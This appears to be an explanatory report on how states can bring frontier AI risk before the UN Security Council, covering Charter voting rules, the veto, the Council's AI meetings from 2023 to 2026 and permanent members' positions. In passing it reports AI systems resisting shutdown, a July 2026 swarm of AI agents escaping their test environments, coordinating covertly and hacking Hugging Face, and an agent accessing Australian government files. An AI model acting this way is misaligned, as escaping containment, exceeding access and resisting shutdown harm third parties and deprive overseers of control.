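# How states can raise frontier AI risk at the United Nations, and what the Security Council veto can stop

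## The Security Council, its votes and frontier AI

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and, under the UN Charter, "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security". Most of its agenda concerns wars and threats of war, but since 2023 it has also met on artificial intelligence. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Some governments worry that these systems could do serious harm in countries that had no say in their development, and they want the Council to take up the issue.

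The United States and China are also two of the five states that can veto the Council's decisions. So a government will not get binding rules for AI developers from the Council if either country objects. It may still get a meeting, a public record and a good deal of attention, because the veto does not apply to votes on whether to hold a discussion.

### Frontier AI and the states that do not build it

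Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier in 2023 is no longer there in 2026. A general-purpose system can perform a wide range of tasks, as the civil-society project CADE explains in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Older AI products typically had one function, such as reading scans or playing chess.

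The survey of evidence that diplomats are most likely to have on their desks is the one by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in the United Kingdom mandated the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Its experts sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by a sustainable-development institute. Two dangers from that scheme matter most for the Security Council:

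- **Misuse**: people use an AI system to do harm, for instance in a cyberattack or in work on a biological or chemical weapon.
- **Loss of control**: an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways that they cannot promptly stop. Bengio and his colleagues class this as a malfunction.

Misuse and loss of control lead to very different diplomatic complaints. A state harmed by misuse can ask a government to find and prosecute the culprit. After a loss of control, there may be nobody who intended the harm, only a company that failed to prevent it and a government that let the company operate.

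The likelihood of a serious loss of control is disputed. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which has 40 members, reported in July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the news outlet Rudaw. The United Nations (2026) summarised the panel's view as a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. The "no guarantee" finding is modest and does not give governments a probability to cite, but it is useful at the UN because it is hard to dismiss as one side's argument. The panel's members, listed in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), include scientists from the United States, China, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and its mandate is strictly scientific and non-political.

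Nearly all states host no frontier AI developer. Their parliaments can regulate how companies sell and use AI at home, but they cannot inspect a data centre abroad, require tests before a foreign company trains a new model, or order that company to switch a model off. These states are still exposed to AI-assisted intrusions from abroad into their hospitals and power grids.

A small state could ask the host government for help bilaterally, but it has little to bargain with, and large states may prefer to talk to each other. In September 2026, according to *AI leaders to brief UN*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Washington and Beijing were discussing a system to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to concern national security. The report's description of the system includes no role for third countries. In the same report, a European diplomat speaking before that month's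 Council briefing on AI argued that AI getting out of control in ways that affect the security of individual states falls "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". President Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

The Council may not be the right place to address frontier AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, in *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, points out that the Council's founders designed it for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, while AI-enabled conflict increasingly involves private companies and systems whose workings outsiders can hardly observe. This is a real handicap, though perhaps a smaller one with frontier developers than with anonymous hackers, because each developer is based in some state's territory and the Council can address that state.

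### Fifteen members, nine votes

Article 23 of the United Nations Charter names the Security Council's five permanent members: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, replacing five each year, and a departing member cannot stand again immediately. Candidates compete within regional groups and need two-thirds of the votes in a secret ballot.

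Small states win these seats. In June 2026 Trinidad and Tobago, unopposed in its region, took 181 votes, while Germany got 104 in a contested group and lost to Austria and Portugal, as the United Nations reported in *General Assembly Elects Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe*. The five newly elected states join on 1 January 2027. Until then the elected members are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. None of these is home to a leading frontier developer, so states that bear the risk without controlling its source formally have a majority on the Council. But many of them depend on the United States or China for things that matter more to them than AI.

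Every member has one vote. Article 27 then provides for two kinds of decision:

- **Procedural matters** need nine votes in favour, from any nine members.
- **All other matters** need nine votes in favour "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

The veto comes from that last phrase, although the Charter uses neither the word "veto" nor "substantive", the diplomats' usual label for non-procedural decisions. A draft on a non-procedural matter fails if a permanent member votes against it, even if it has the nine votes it needs. A draft with only eight votes fails for lack of support, whether or not a permanent member opposes it.

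In practice, the Security Council has never required all five permanent members to vote in favour, though "concurring votes", read literally, might seem to require it. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by the independent monitoring organisation Security Council Report, explains that the Council treats a permanent member that abstains or is absent as concurring. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, a case that the reference site The Procedure of the UN Security Council discusses. A permanent member that dislikes a text on AI can therefore let it pass without endorsing it.

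A Security Council decision needs votes in favour from nine of the fifteen members. The five permanent members therefore cannot pass anything without four elected ones. On a procedural question, nine elected members could outvote all five permanent members. Any seven members can block any decision by not voting for it, since that leaves at most eight votes in favour. Because only votes in favour count towards the nine, an abstention on a procedural question has the same effect as a vote against. A government trying to get AI onto the agenda therefore has to find nine members willing to vote for it.

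The Charter does not list which decisions are procedural, but the Council's practice has settled that several are, including putting a matter on the agenda, inviting outside speakers and suspending a meeting. On these votes, a permanent member's "no" is one vote out of fifteen, not a veto (Security Council Report, *UN Security Council Working Methods*, 2024). A decision telling a state to do something about its AI companies is plainly not procedural.

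### What can come out of a meeting

The outcome of a Council meeting can range from speeches alone to an order that binds every UN member. The table lists the possible outcomes from weakest to strongest, and draws on the Security Council Report handbook and the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*.

| Outcome | What it takes | Who can stop it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
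| Discussion | Nine votes if a member contests the agenda, otherwise no vote | Seven members that withhold support | Puts states' positions on record if the meeting is public |
| Press statement | Consensus | Any member | Political message, not a decision |
| Presidential statement | Consensus, at a formal meeting | Any member | Formal decision, rarely worded as an order |
| Resolution that recommends | Nine votes and no permanent member against | Any permanent member, or seven members that withhold support | Formal decision without a duty to comply |
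| Resolution that binds | Nine votes and no permanent member against | Any permanent member, or seven members that withhold support | Duty on all UN members to comply |

Discussion may be worth more than its place at the bottom suggests. Researchers at the NYU Center argue that when states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates, they gradually build customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and what they believe the law requires. That may happen, but it would be slow, and a custom on frontier AI seems unlikely to form while the states with most of the frontier AI reject it.

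Members of the UN Security Council can sometimes issue a press statement soon after an attack, but all fifteen must agree on the wording, which can limit what it says. After the strikes on Doha in September 2025, they condemned "the recent strikes in Doha" and regretted the loss of life. The sentence condemning the strikes gave the place and date but did not say who carried them out. A state that sought a press statement about an AI incident might well get a similar one, which described the harm but did not name the company or its host government.

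Presidential statements carry more weight. The Council's president reads them out, or announces them, at a formal meeting, and they count as decisions of the Council. They need consensus, which means that no member blocks the text, but a member can let a statement pass without fully supporting it. In August 2015 Venezuela let a statement on Syria pass and then distanced itself from it in the same meeting (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, *Dissociation by Venezuela from a presidential statement on Syria*). A country with large AI companies could do the same with a statement on frontier AI.

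Any UN member may submit a draft resolution, including one that has no seat on the Council, but the Council votes on it only if one of its fifteen members asks. Whether an adopted resolution binds states depends mostly on its wording. When the Council "decides" something, states must comply, because under Article 25 of the UN Charter they have agreed to carry out its decisions. When it "calls upon" states to do something, it is making a recommendation. One resolution can contain both, so a resolution on AI might call upon governments to test frontier systems before release and decide that they must report serious incidents.

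Recommendations for settling disputes usually come under Chapter VI of the Charter, and binding measures under Chapter VII. To act under Chapter VII, the Council first finds, under Article 39, a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose sanctions or authorise force. However, in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that whether a resolution is binding depends not only on the Charter provisions invoked but also on its terms, the discussions behind it and the circumstances generally.

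The order in the table reflects political weight and usual content, not legal force. *Understanding Notes by the President as "decisions" of the Security Council* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) notes that the Charter refers to "decisions" and never uses the word "resolution", and that the Council may publish a decision in any format. The paper correctly concludes that a presidential statement with mandatory language binds as much as a resolution with the same language. It also uses "decision" more broadly than everyday speech does, so a resolution that only recommends still counts as a decision to recommend.

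A press statement can be harder to get than a resolution, because a single elected member can block the statement but cannot block a resolution alone. A permanent member that is firmly opposed can block any of the written outcomes. If it is merely unhappy, a resolution may be easier to get than a statement in its name, because it can abstain on the resolution.

### The General Assembly

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each and no veto, which makes it attractive to a small state with a popular cause. But the Assembly mostly makes recommendations, and it cannot impose sanctions on a state or order it to regulate a company. Reuters' *Austria, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe elected to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the Council as the only UN body that can make legally binding decisions. This is slightly too strong, since judgments of the International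 Court of Justice bind the parties to a case, but it is close enough as a comparison of the Council with the Assembly.

The Assembly can run much of the UN on its own authority. It elects the Council's ten non-permanent members and can set up new bodies. In 2025 it created the scientific panel on AI through resolution 79/325, which no permanent member could veto.

### "Emergency" meetings and "extraordinary" sessions

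The Security Council's rules set out no separate procedure for urgent meetings and no higher threshold for calling them, although governments and newspapers often speak of an emergency or extraordinary session. Five short rules, which the United Nations publishes as *Chapter I* of the Provisional Rules of Procedure, cover when and where the Council meets. The president calls a meeting whenever he or she thinks one necessary, and must leave no more than fourteen days between meetings. The president "shall" also call one when a Council member asks, or when certain others bring a matter to the Council. The rules also provide for "periodic meetings" twice a year, which survive as occasional gatherings of ministers or heads of government.

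The Security Council needs no extraordinary sessions because Article 28 of the Charter requires it to be able to function continuously, with every member represented at UN headquarters at all times. An "emergency meeting" of the Council is an ordinary meeting that someone asked for at short notice.

The General Assembly works in annual sessions, and "emergency" has a technical meaning there. An emergency special session is called within 24 hours under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, when a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting. The Council can request such a session itself, and in practice it treats the request as procedural, so nine votes are enough and no permanent member can veto it. A foreign minister who demands "an emergency session of the UN" after an AI incident could therefore mean either body, and the government has to specify which in the letter that follows.

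## What the Council has done on AI since 2023

Since July 2023 the Security Council has held at least six formal meetings on AI or new technology more broadly. Only one, a briefing France convened on 23 September 2026, focused on frontier AI and the danger of losing control of it. As of December 2026 the Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or presidential statement on frontier AI.

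All six meetings happened because the country holding the monthly presidency wanted them. None began with a complaint from a state harmed by an AI system, so nobody knows how the Council would receive one. But presidents that wanted to discuss AI seem to have had little trouble doing so, including three elected members (South Korea, Greece and Latvia).

The table also lists Arria-formula meetings, which Council members host informally and where the Council cannot adopt anything. At a briefing, invited speakers go first and Council members respond. In an open debate, states outside the Council can also take part.

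| Date | Convener | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| December 2023 | Albania, United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula | Hate speech and false information |
| May 2024 | Switzerland | Arria-formula | AI's potential in peace operations |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | AI in general, including its use in war |
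| 4 April 2025 | Greece, France, South Korea | Arria-formula | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | AI in general, including its use in war |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Frontier AI and loss of control |
| 29 October 2026 | Greece | Open debate | New technology and security at sea |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Open debate | New technology and conflict resolution |

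### The first meetings, 2023 to 2025

The United Kingdom held the Council's first formal meeting on AI during its presidency in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The briefers were Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng. Guterres welcomed the idea of a new UN body for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to a Straits Times article published three years later.

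The Arria-formula meetings that followed covered narrower or less contentious subjects. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted one in December 2023 on AI's role in spreading hate speech and disinformation. At the meeting that Greece, France and South Korea hosted in April 2025, most participating members wanted the Council to stay involved, and several discussed how AI could help peacekeepers, for example by giving early warning of violence. One member suggested that the Council as a whole could review new technologies periodically, as some of its committees have at times been asked to do. Another stressed state sovereignty and opposed the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

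The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Guterres asked for "international guard-rails" and said that recent wars had become testing grounds for military AI, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed a multilateral research institute that would pool resources. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wanted governments to harmonise their regulation so that it would not hinder open-source models. He also told the Council there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk".

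LeCun's briefing shows how the choice of briefers affects what a meeting puts on record. He was talking about the systems of 2024, and the Council has since heard about far more capable ones. Still, a diplomat could have left the chamber that day thinking, on the authority of one of the field's best-known scientists, that loss of control was a worry for later.

South Korea's briefers in September 2025 included Yoshua Bengio, who thinks nearly the opposite. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the open debate, the main event of South Korea's presidency, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bengio said by video that scientists still did not know how to design AI systems that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. He argued that governments need to plan for loss of control even if it is unlikely, according to an automatic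 transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also asked for technology to verify AI agreements, because countries that do not trust each other will want to check compliance, and he backed international "red lines" against unacceptable risks. Yejin Choi of Stanford, the other outside briefer, was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. She wanted public investment in smaller systems that need less data.

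Several governments without frontier developers asked for rules. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies" with immense power over everyone else, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. The US representative rejected international control of AI governance outright.

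Much of the rest of the debate was about war. Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister argued that AI lowers the threshold for using force and leaves less time for diplomacy. Poland's president thought the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concluded that speakers had raised such a wide range of threats that the Council would need to narrow its focus before doing more.

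Military AI and frontier AI overlap, since an army can use a frontier model. But a dispute about military AI concerns what a state does with its weapons, a subject the Council is used to handling, while a loss of control over a frontier model could begin in peacetime, during a company's own tests. A small state preparing a complaint about a frontier system should therefore not assume that the governments that want rules for autonomous weapons will support it.

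### The frontier AI briefing of September 2026

In July 2026, two months before France's briefing, a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts the incident and describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

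Council members were also due to hold an informal interactive dialogue on 2 September. This format is private and leaves no official record, and there seems to be no public account of the dialogue.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the briefing on 23 September. Bengio was to speak first, followed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, were to join remotely, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The planned speakers included representatives of both the company whose agents had carried out the July attack and the company they had attacked.

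Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Amodei's requests included international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

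Altman and Amodei also wanted common standards for testing frontier models. Amodei linked these standards to verification, so that states could assess what a system can do. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio went further and called for governments to license frontier AI. Licensing would let a government refuse a company permission, a much larger intrusion than requiring it to report accidents.

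Company executives have an interest in which rules governments choose, and common testing standards may suit large developers that can afford to meet them. Still, a small state could quote Amodei to a reluctant Council. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that he called the risks serious enough to matter to the Council itself, not only to ministries of economy or technology.

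Delangue disagreed about the main danger. He was less worried about powerful AI itself than about unequal access to it, between attackers and defenders and between powerful states and the rest. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that his company, Hugging Face, had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this view because its business depends on open models. Even so, his argument raises a problem for small states, because a rule that keeps the strongest models away from attackers could also keep them away from a small country's own defenders.

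While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australia has no seat on the Council but could still have asked for a meeting about the intrusion. There is no sign that it lodged a complaint with the Council that day.

### The debates that Greece and Latvia convened

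Greece and Latvia used their presidencies in October and November 2026 to keep the Council discussing new technology, though neither made frontier AI the main subject.

Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis chaired Greece's 29 October open debate on emerging technologies and maritime security. The planned briefers were Guterres's chief of staff, the journalist Fareed Zakaria and the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority, according to Elbalad's preview, *مجلس الأمن يبحث اليوم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي والتقنيات الناشئة على أمن الملاحة*. Greece warned in its concept note that drones, cyber tools and AI were becoming cheap enough for armed groups with few conventional weapons to disrupt shipping on a large scale. The European Union's ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, said at the debate that AI used at sea must stay under human control, according to Elbalad's *الاتحاد الأوروبي*.

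Mitsotakis himself spent much of his national statement on the law of the sea, particularly a maritime boundary agreement between Turkey and Libya that Greece considers illegal (text in iEnergeia.gr's *Κυρ. Μητσοτάκης*). A debate about technology can easily turn into one about an older dispute, and a small state takes that risk when it picks a broad theme to avoid opposition.

Latvia, an elected member with fewer than two million people, held an open debate on 24 November on "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". The debate covered the use of AI and autonomous systems in war, mediation and peacekeeping, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), and Latvia had planned for technology-sector representatives to brief members. President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired it. He called for developers to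 test AI models before releasing them publicly, for independent evaluation of those models and for sharing information about incidents, as Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026) reported. These proposals are close to what the briefers had asked for in September.

India, which spoke as a guest, was more concerned about terrorists and other non-state groups misusing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). It also wanted discussion of autonomous weapons to stay within the existing weapons convention.

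Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, had said at the start of the month that the Council did not intend to create a global regulatory framework for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. So even one of the Council's most active members on AI was not asking it to regulate the industry. This restraint is probably sensible, since an attempt to regulate would fail, and a more modest aim gives sceptical members less to object to.

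### Where the permanent members stand

The United States has changed its position the most since 2023. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Council meeting on AI, urged states to condemn its malicious use and said the United States was working to set rules and "mobilize a collective response". Nine months later, under a new administration, the US representative told the Council that his country "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI governance. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress.

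The United States kept to that position in September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted the Council and similar bodies to focus on sharing best practices that help countries build their own expertise. He also said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

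However, the United States sent Kratsios to the chamber to say this, when it could have sent a junior diplomat or argued that the Council should not discuss AI at all. Its stated objection was to global rules, and it was discussing an incident channel with China at about the same time. A small state might therefore find that Washington tolerates a meeting about a particular incident, though probably less readily if the meeting were about an American company.

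China's language has been friendlier to international cooperation. After the "runaway horse" warning of 2023, Vice-Minister Ma Zhaoxu called in September 2025 for a consensus on global AI governance. In September 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight on development and security. None of this commits China to accept Council decisions about Chinese developers. China risks little by supporting "global governance" while the United States is sure to block it, and the Council has not yet tested how China would respond to an actual draft.

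Russia has been the most consistent doubter of the Council's role. At the December 2024 meeting, it warned against imposing rules and norms led by the West. Russia separately objects to the Council as a venue. According to Security Council Report in August 2025, it worries that the Council will pre-empt the results of other UN processes, such as the group of government experts on autonomous weapons and the working group on the security of information technology. A month later, Russia again argued that Council work would duplicate efforts elsewhere, which the Stimson Center called a "long-standing view".

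In September 2026 Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that reducing the risks of AI starts with human control over it. But he said each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. A month later, before Greece's debate, Russia still had reservations about bringing AI broadly within the Council's remit, according to Elbalad.

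Russia has a reasonable point about autonomous weapons, which have had their own expert group in Geneva for years. The point is weaker for loss of control, because states did not create either of those forums to deal with a commercial AI system that its own developer fails to stop. The Council can also meet on AI without Russia accepting it as a separate subject. South Korea, France, Greece and Latvia all held their AI meetings under the Council's general agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security".

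The United Kingdom started the Council's discussion of AI in 2023 and has since become more worried about AI companies. In December 2024 its delegate talked about the Council of Europe's AI treaty and British funding to help six African countries build AI capacity. In September 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, praised AI's value for early warning but also listed dangers such as miscalculation and unintended escalation in armed conflict, as WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reported. A year later Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that technology leaders were right to say the world cannot rely on them alone to prevent catastrophe. He wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe, its developers were transparent and countries were better prepared for accidents. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency, which suggests it sees the Council as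 one venue among several.

France now asks for the most. In December 2024 it wanted the Council to make more use of AI in monitoring sanctions, and in September 2025 it spoke of using AI for peace and the common good. By September 2026 Barrot had compared AI to the atom at the start of the nuclear age and said that the international community had to regulate it. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, and argued that AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. France also argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

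A small state could therefore expect France, and probably the United Kingdom, to listen to it. Both have permanent seats, so they would still be on the Council after an elected ally's two-year term ended.

### The texts, and a new expert group

The Council has come closest to a text on AI with a presidential statement of 21 October 2024 on science, technology and innovation (S/PRST/2024/6), drafted by Switzerland. It expresses the Council's commitment to consider scientific advances more systematically, particularly their effects on international peace and security. The statement covers science as a whole, and experts who briefed the Council that month discussed treatments for paralysis as well as emerging technologies, according to the United Nations. But a government that wants a meeting on frontier AI can quote the commitment, which the United States, China and Russia did not block.

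As of March 2026, Security Council Report's selection of Council documents on technology, *UN Documents for Technologies*, contained only one presidential statement and no resolution. News reports on the meetings of September, October and November 2026 mention no agreed text either. The General Assembly did adopt a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024.

Council members can struggle to agree on even a passing reference to technology. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years on 11 September 2026, after reportedly tense talks over which groups to name and how to word the reference to new technology. Terrorists' use of AI should be one of the easier subjects for the fifteen governments to condemn together, whereas a statement on frontier AI would also have to deal with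 companies that some of them want to protect.

Some members have avoided the need for consensus by speaking only for themselves. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, whose term on the Council ended that day, issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The four recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and security, said that states must use AI in accordance with international law, and promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate", which is UN language for keeping a matter under consideration. As the Stimson Center pointed out, they took no position on how the world should govern AI. The Center sees this as an advantage because interested members can follow AI's effects on security without a fight over jurisdiction. That may be right, but the statement binds nobody and represents only four of the fifteen members, not including the United Kingdom.

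In the September 2025 debate, Slovenia had also suggested that the Council receive regular briefings on how AI affects its work. In a report on technology, Security Council Report (2026) recommended an informal expert group. It argued that the Council should learn about the dangers of a new technology before a crisis, because they may become fully visible only after large-scale deployment, when they are harder to contain.

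Greece and Latvia took up the idea and, on 23 October 2026, launched an Informal Expert Group on technology, peace and security, according to Standart's *Русия среща нов противник начело на Съвета за сигурност*, a Bulgarian news report. Eight other Council members joined, but press coverage of the launch does not name them. The group's stated job is to examine the security implications of technological change and exchange expertise about them. It has no known power to adopt anything in the Council's name. Latvia was to chair the first meeting in November, but there appears to be no public report that it took place.

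Ten members would be enough to carry a contested agenda vote, which needs nine. Joining an expert group does not oblige a country to vote for a contested meeting, and some of the ten may have joined mainly to monitor the others. Still, a small state seeking nine votes on an AI incident would do well to start with this group, and to start soon, because Greece leaves the Council on 31 December 2026 and Latvia a year later.

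## Showing that an AI risk threatens international peace

Even sympathetic Council members will want to know why a dangerous AI system is a matter for them rather than for a product-safety regulator. A government can answer using two tests in the UN Charter. The easier one to meet is that a dispute or situation is likely to endanger international peace, which allows the Council to discuss it and make recommendations. The harder one is that there is a threat to the peace, which the Council must find before it can impose measures under Chapter VII.

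Frontier AI probably already passes the easier test. Whether it passes the harder one depends mostly on which risk a government chooses to describe. The Council's record on diseases, climate change and weapons of mass destruction is a fair guide to which descriptions work.

### The two tests

Article 34 of the United Nations Charter lets the Security Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that "might lead to international friction or give rise to a dispute", to determine whether it is likely to endanger international peace and security. A government therefore does not have to prove the danger before it writes to the Council. Under Article 35, any UN member may bring such a situation to the Council's attention. If an AI agent built in one country broke into another country's ministry, that would surely qualify, because the break-in would at least cause friction between the two governments.

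Under Article 36, the Council can recommend ways to settle a dispute or situation that looks likely to endanger peace. For example, it could recommend that the host government hold a joint inquiry with the victim, though the host would be free to refuse.

Once the Council has found a threat to the peace under Article 39, it can make recommendations or decide on measures that bind every UN member. The non-military measures in Article 41 include cutting economic relations and interrupting "means of communication". In 1945 that phrase covered telegraph cables and radio, and today it could presumably include a company's connections to foreign networks.

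The exact line between the two tests is hard to draw, because identifying any threat partly involves prediction. The Charter's drafters left the terms undefined because they expected the causes of war to change in ways they could not foresee.

### How much freedom the Council has

The best-known ruling on Article 39 came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council created in 1993. Duško Tadić, the first person it tried, argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court. The Appeals Chamber rejected his argument on 2 October 1995, holding that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39. The judges thought that aggression lends itself to legal definition, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept".

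The judges did require the Council to stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. The first purpose includes preventing threats to the peace, so a finding that AI poses such a threat would be within that limit. Article 2(7) poses more difficulty because it keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and a host government could argue that licensing AI companies is one of those matters. But harm in another country is not essentially domestic, and Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Because of that exception, the host government's argument works better against a recommendation than against a binding order.

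This freedom can also hurt a small state. The Tadić judges were reviewing a threat that the Council had already found, but no court can make the Council find one. The International Court of Justice has said that it has no general power to review the decisions of UN organs. So a government that wants an Article 39 finding needs good legal arguments mainly to help it win votes in the Council.

### What the Council has accepted before

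At a summit on 31 January 1992, the Security Council's members stated that "non-military sources of instability" in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields had become threats to peace and security. They added that the UN membership as a whole should solve these problems through "the appropriate bodies". Supporters of Council action on AI can cite this statement, but so can opponents who argue that the issue belongs in other UN bodies.

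The table shows how the Council has worded five dangers since then, including one draft that failed.

| Date | Subject | Description of the danger | Vote | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2000 | HIV/AIDS (resolution 1308) | "may pose a risk to stability and security" | 15 to 0 | Voluntary steps, mostly for peacekeepers |
| 28 April 2004 | Weapons of mass destruction (resolution 1540) | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | 15 to 0 | Binding duties on all states |
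| 18 September 2014 | Ebola (resolution 2177) | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | 15 to 0 | Voluntary aid and open borders |
| 1 July 2020 | COVID-19 (resolution 2532) | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | 15 to 0 | A ceasefire in conflicts on the Council's agenda |
| 13 December 2021 | Climate change (draft) | "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability" | 12 to 2, with 1 abstention; vetoed | A report from the Secretary-General |

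**HIV/AIDS.** The United States brought health to the Security Council in January 2000, when Vice President Al Gore chaired a meeting on AIDS in Africa. Resolution 1308 followed six months later. Its wording is weaker than either Charter test, since the Council said only that the pandemic "may" pose a risk if unchecked. The Council also stayed close to its own work by focusing on training, counselling and voluntary testing for peacekeepers. A state could probably get a similarly modest text on AI, such as one about protecting peacekeeping missions from AI-assisted attacks, but it would do little for a hospital that an AI agent had shut down.

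**Ebola.** The Council went much further in 2014, when it adopted resolution 2177 on the Ebola outbreak. The Global Observatory, a website on international affairs, describes it as the first Council resolution to call a health issue a threat to international peace and security. It had a record number of co-sponsors. The United States counted 130 on the day of the vote, and The Global Observatory later gave 134.

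*With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (United Nations, 2014) is a press release that reproduces the resolution, which contains an argument other states could usefully copy. The Council reasoned that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries, could lead to civil unrest and might exceed their governments' capacity to respond, rather than pointing only to the number of deaths. The presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had asked for international help less than three weeks before the resolution was adopted. A small state could use the same reasoning about AI if, say, an attack on its power grid was causing unrest that its police could not handle.

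However, the Council found a threat to the peace but imposed no duties on anyone. It "encourages", "urges" and "calls on" governments to act, and "decides" only to keep the matter under consideration. An Article 39 finding therefore does not have to lead to sanctions. A host government might accept the word "threat" if the Council otherwise asked only for cooperation, knowing that others could quote the finding later.

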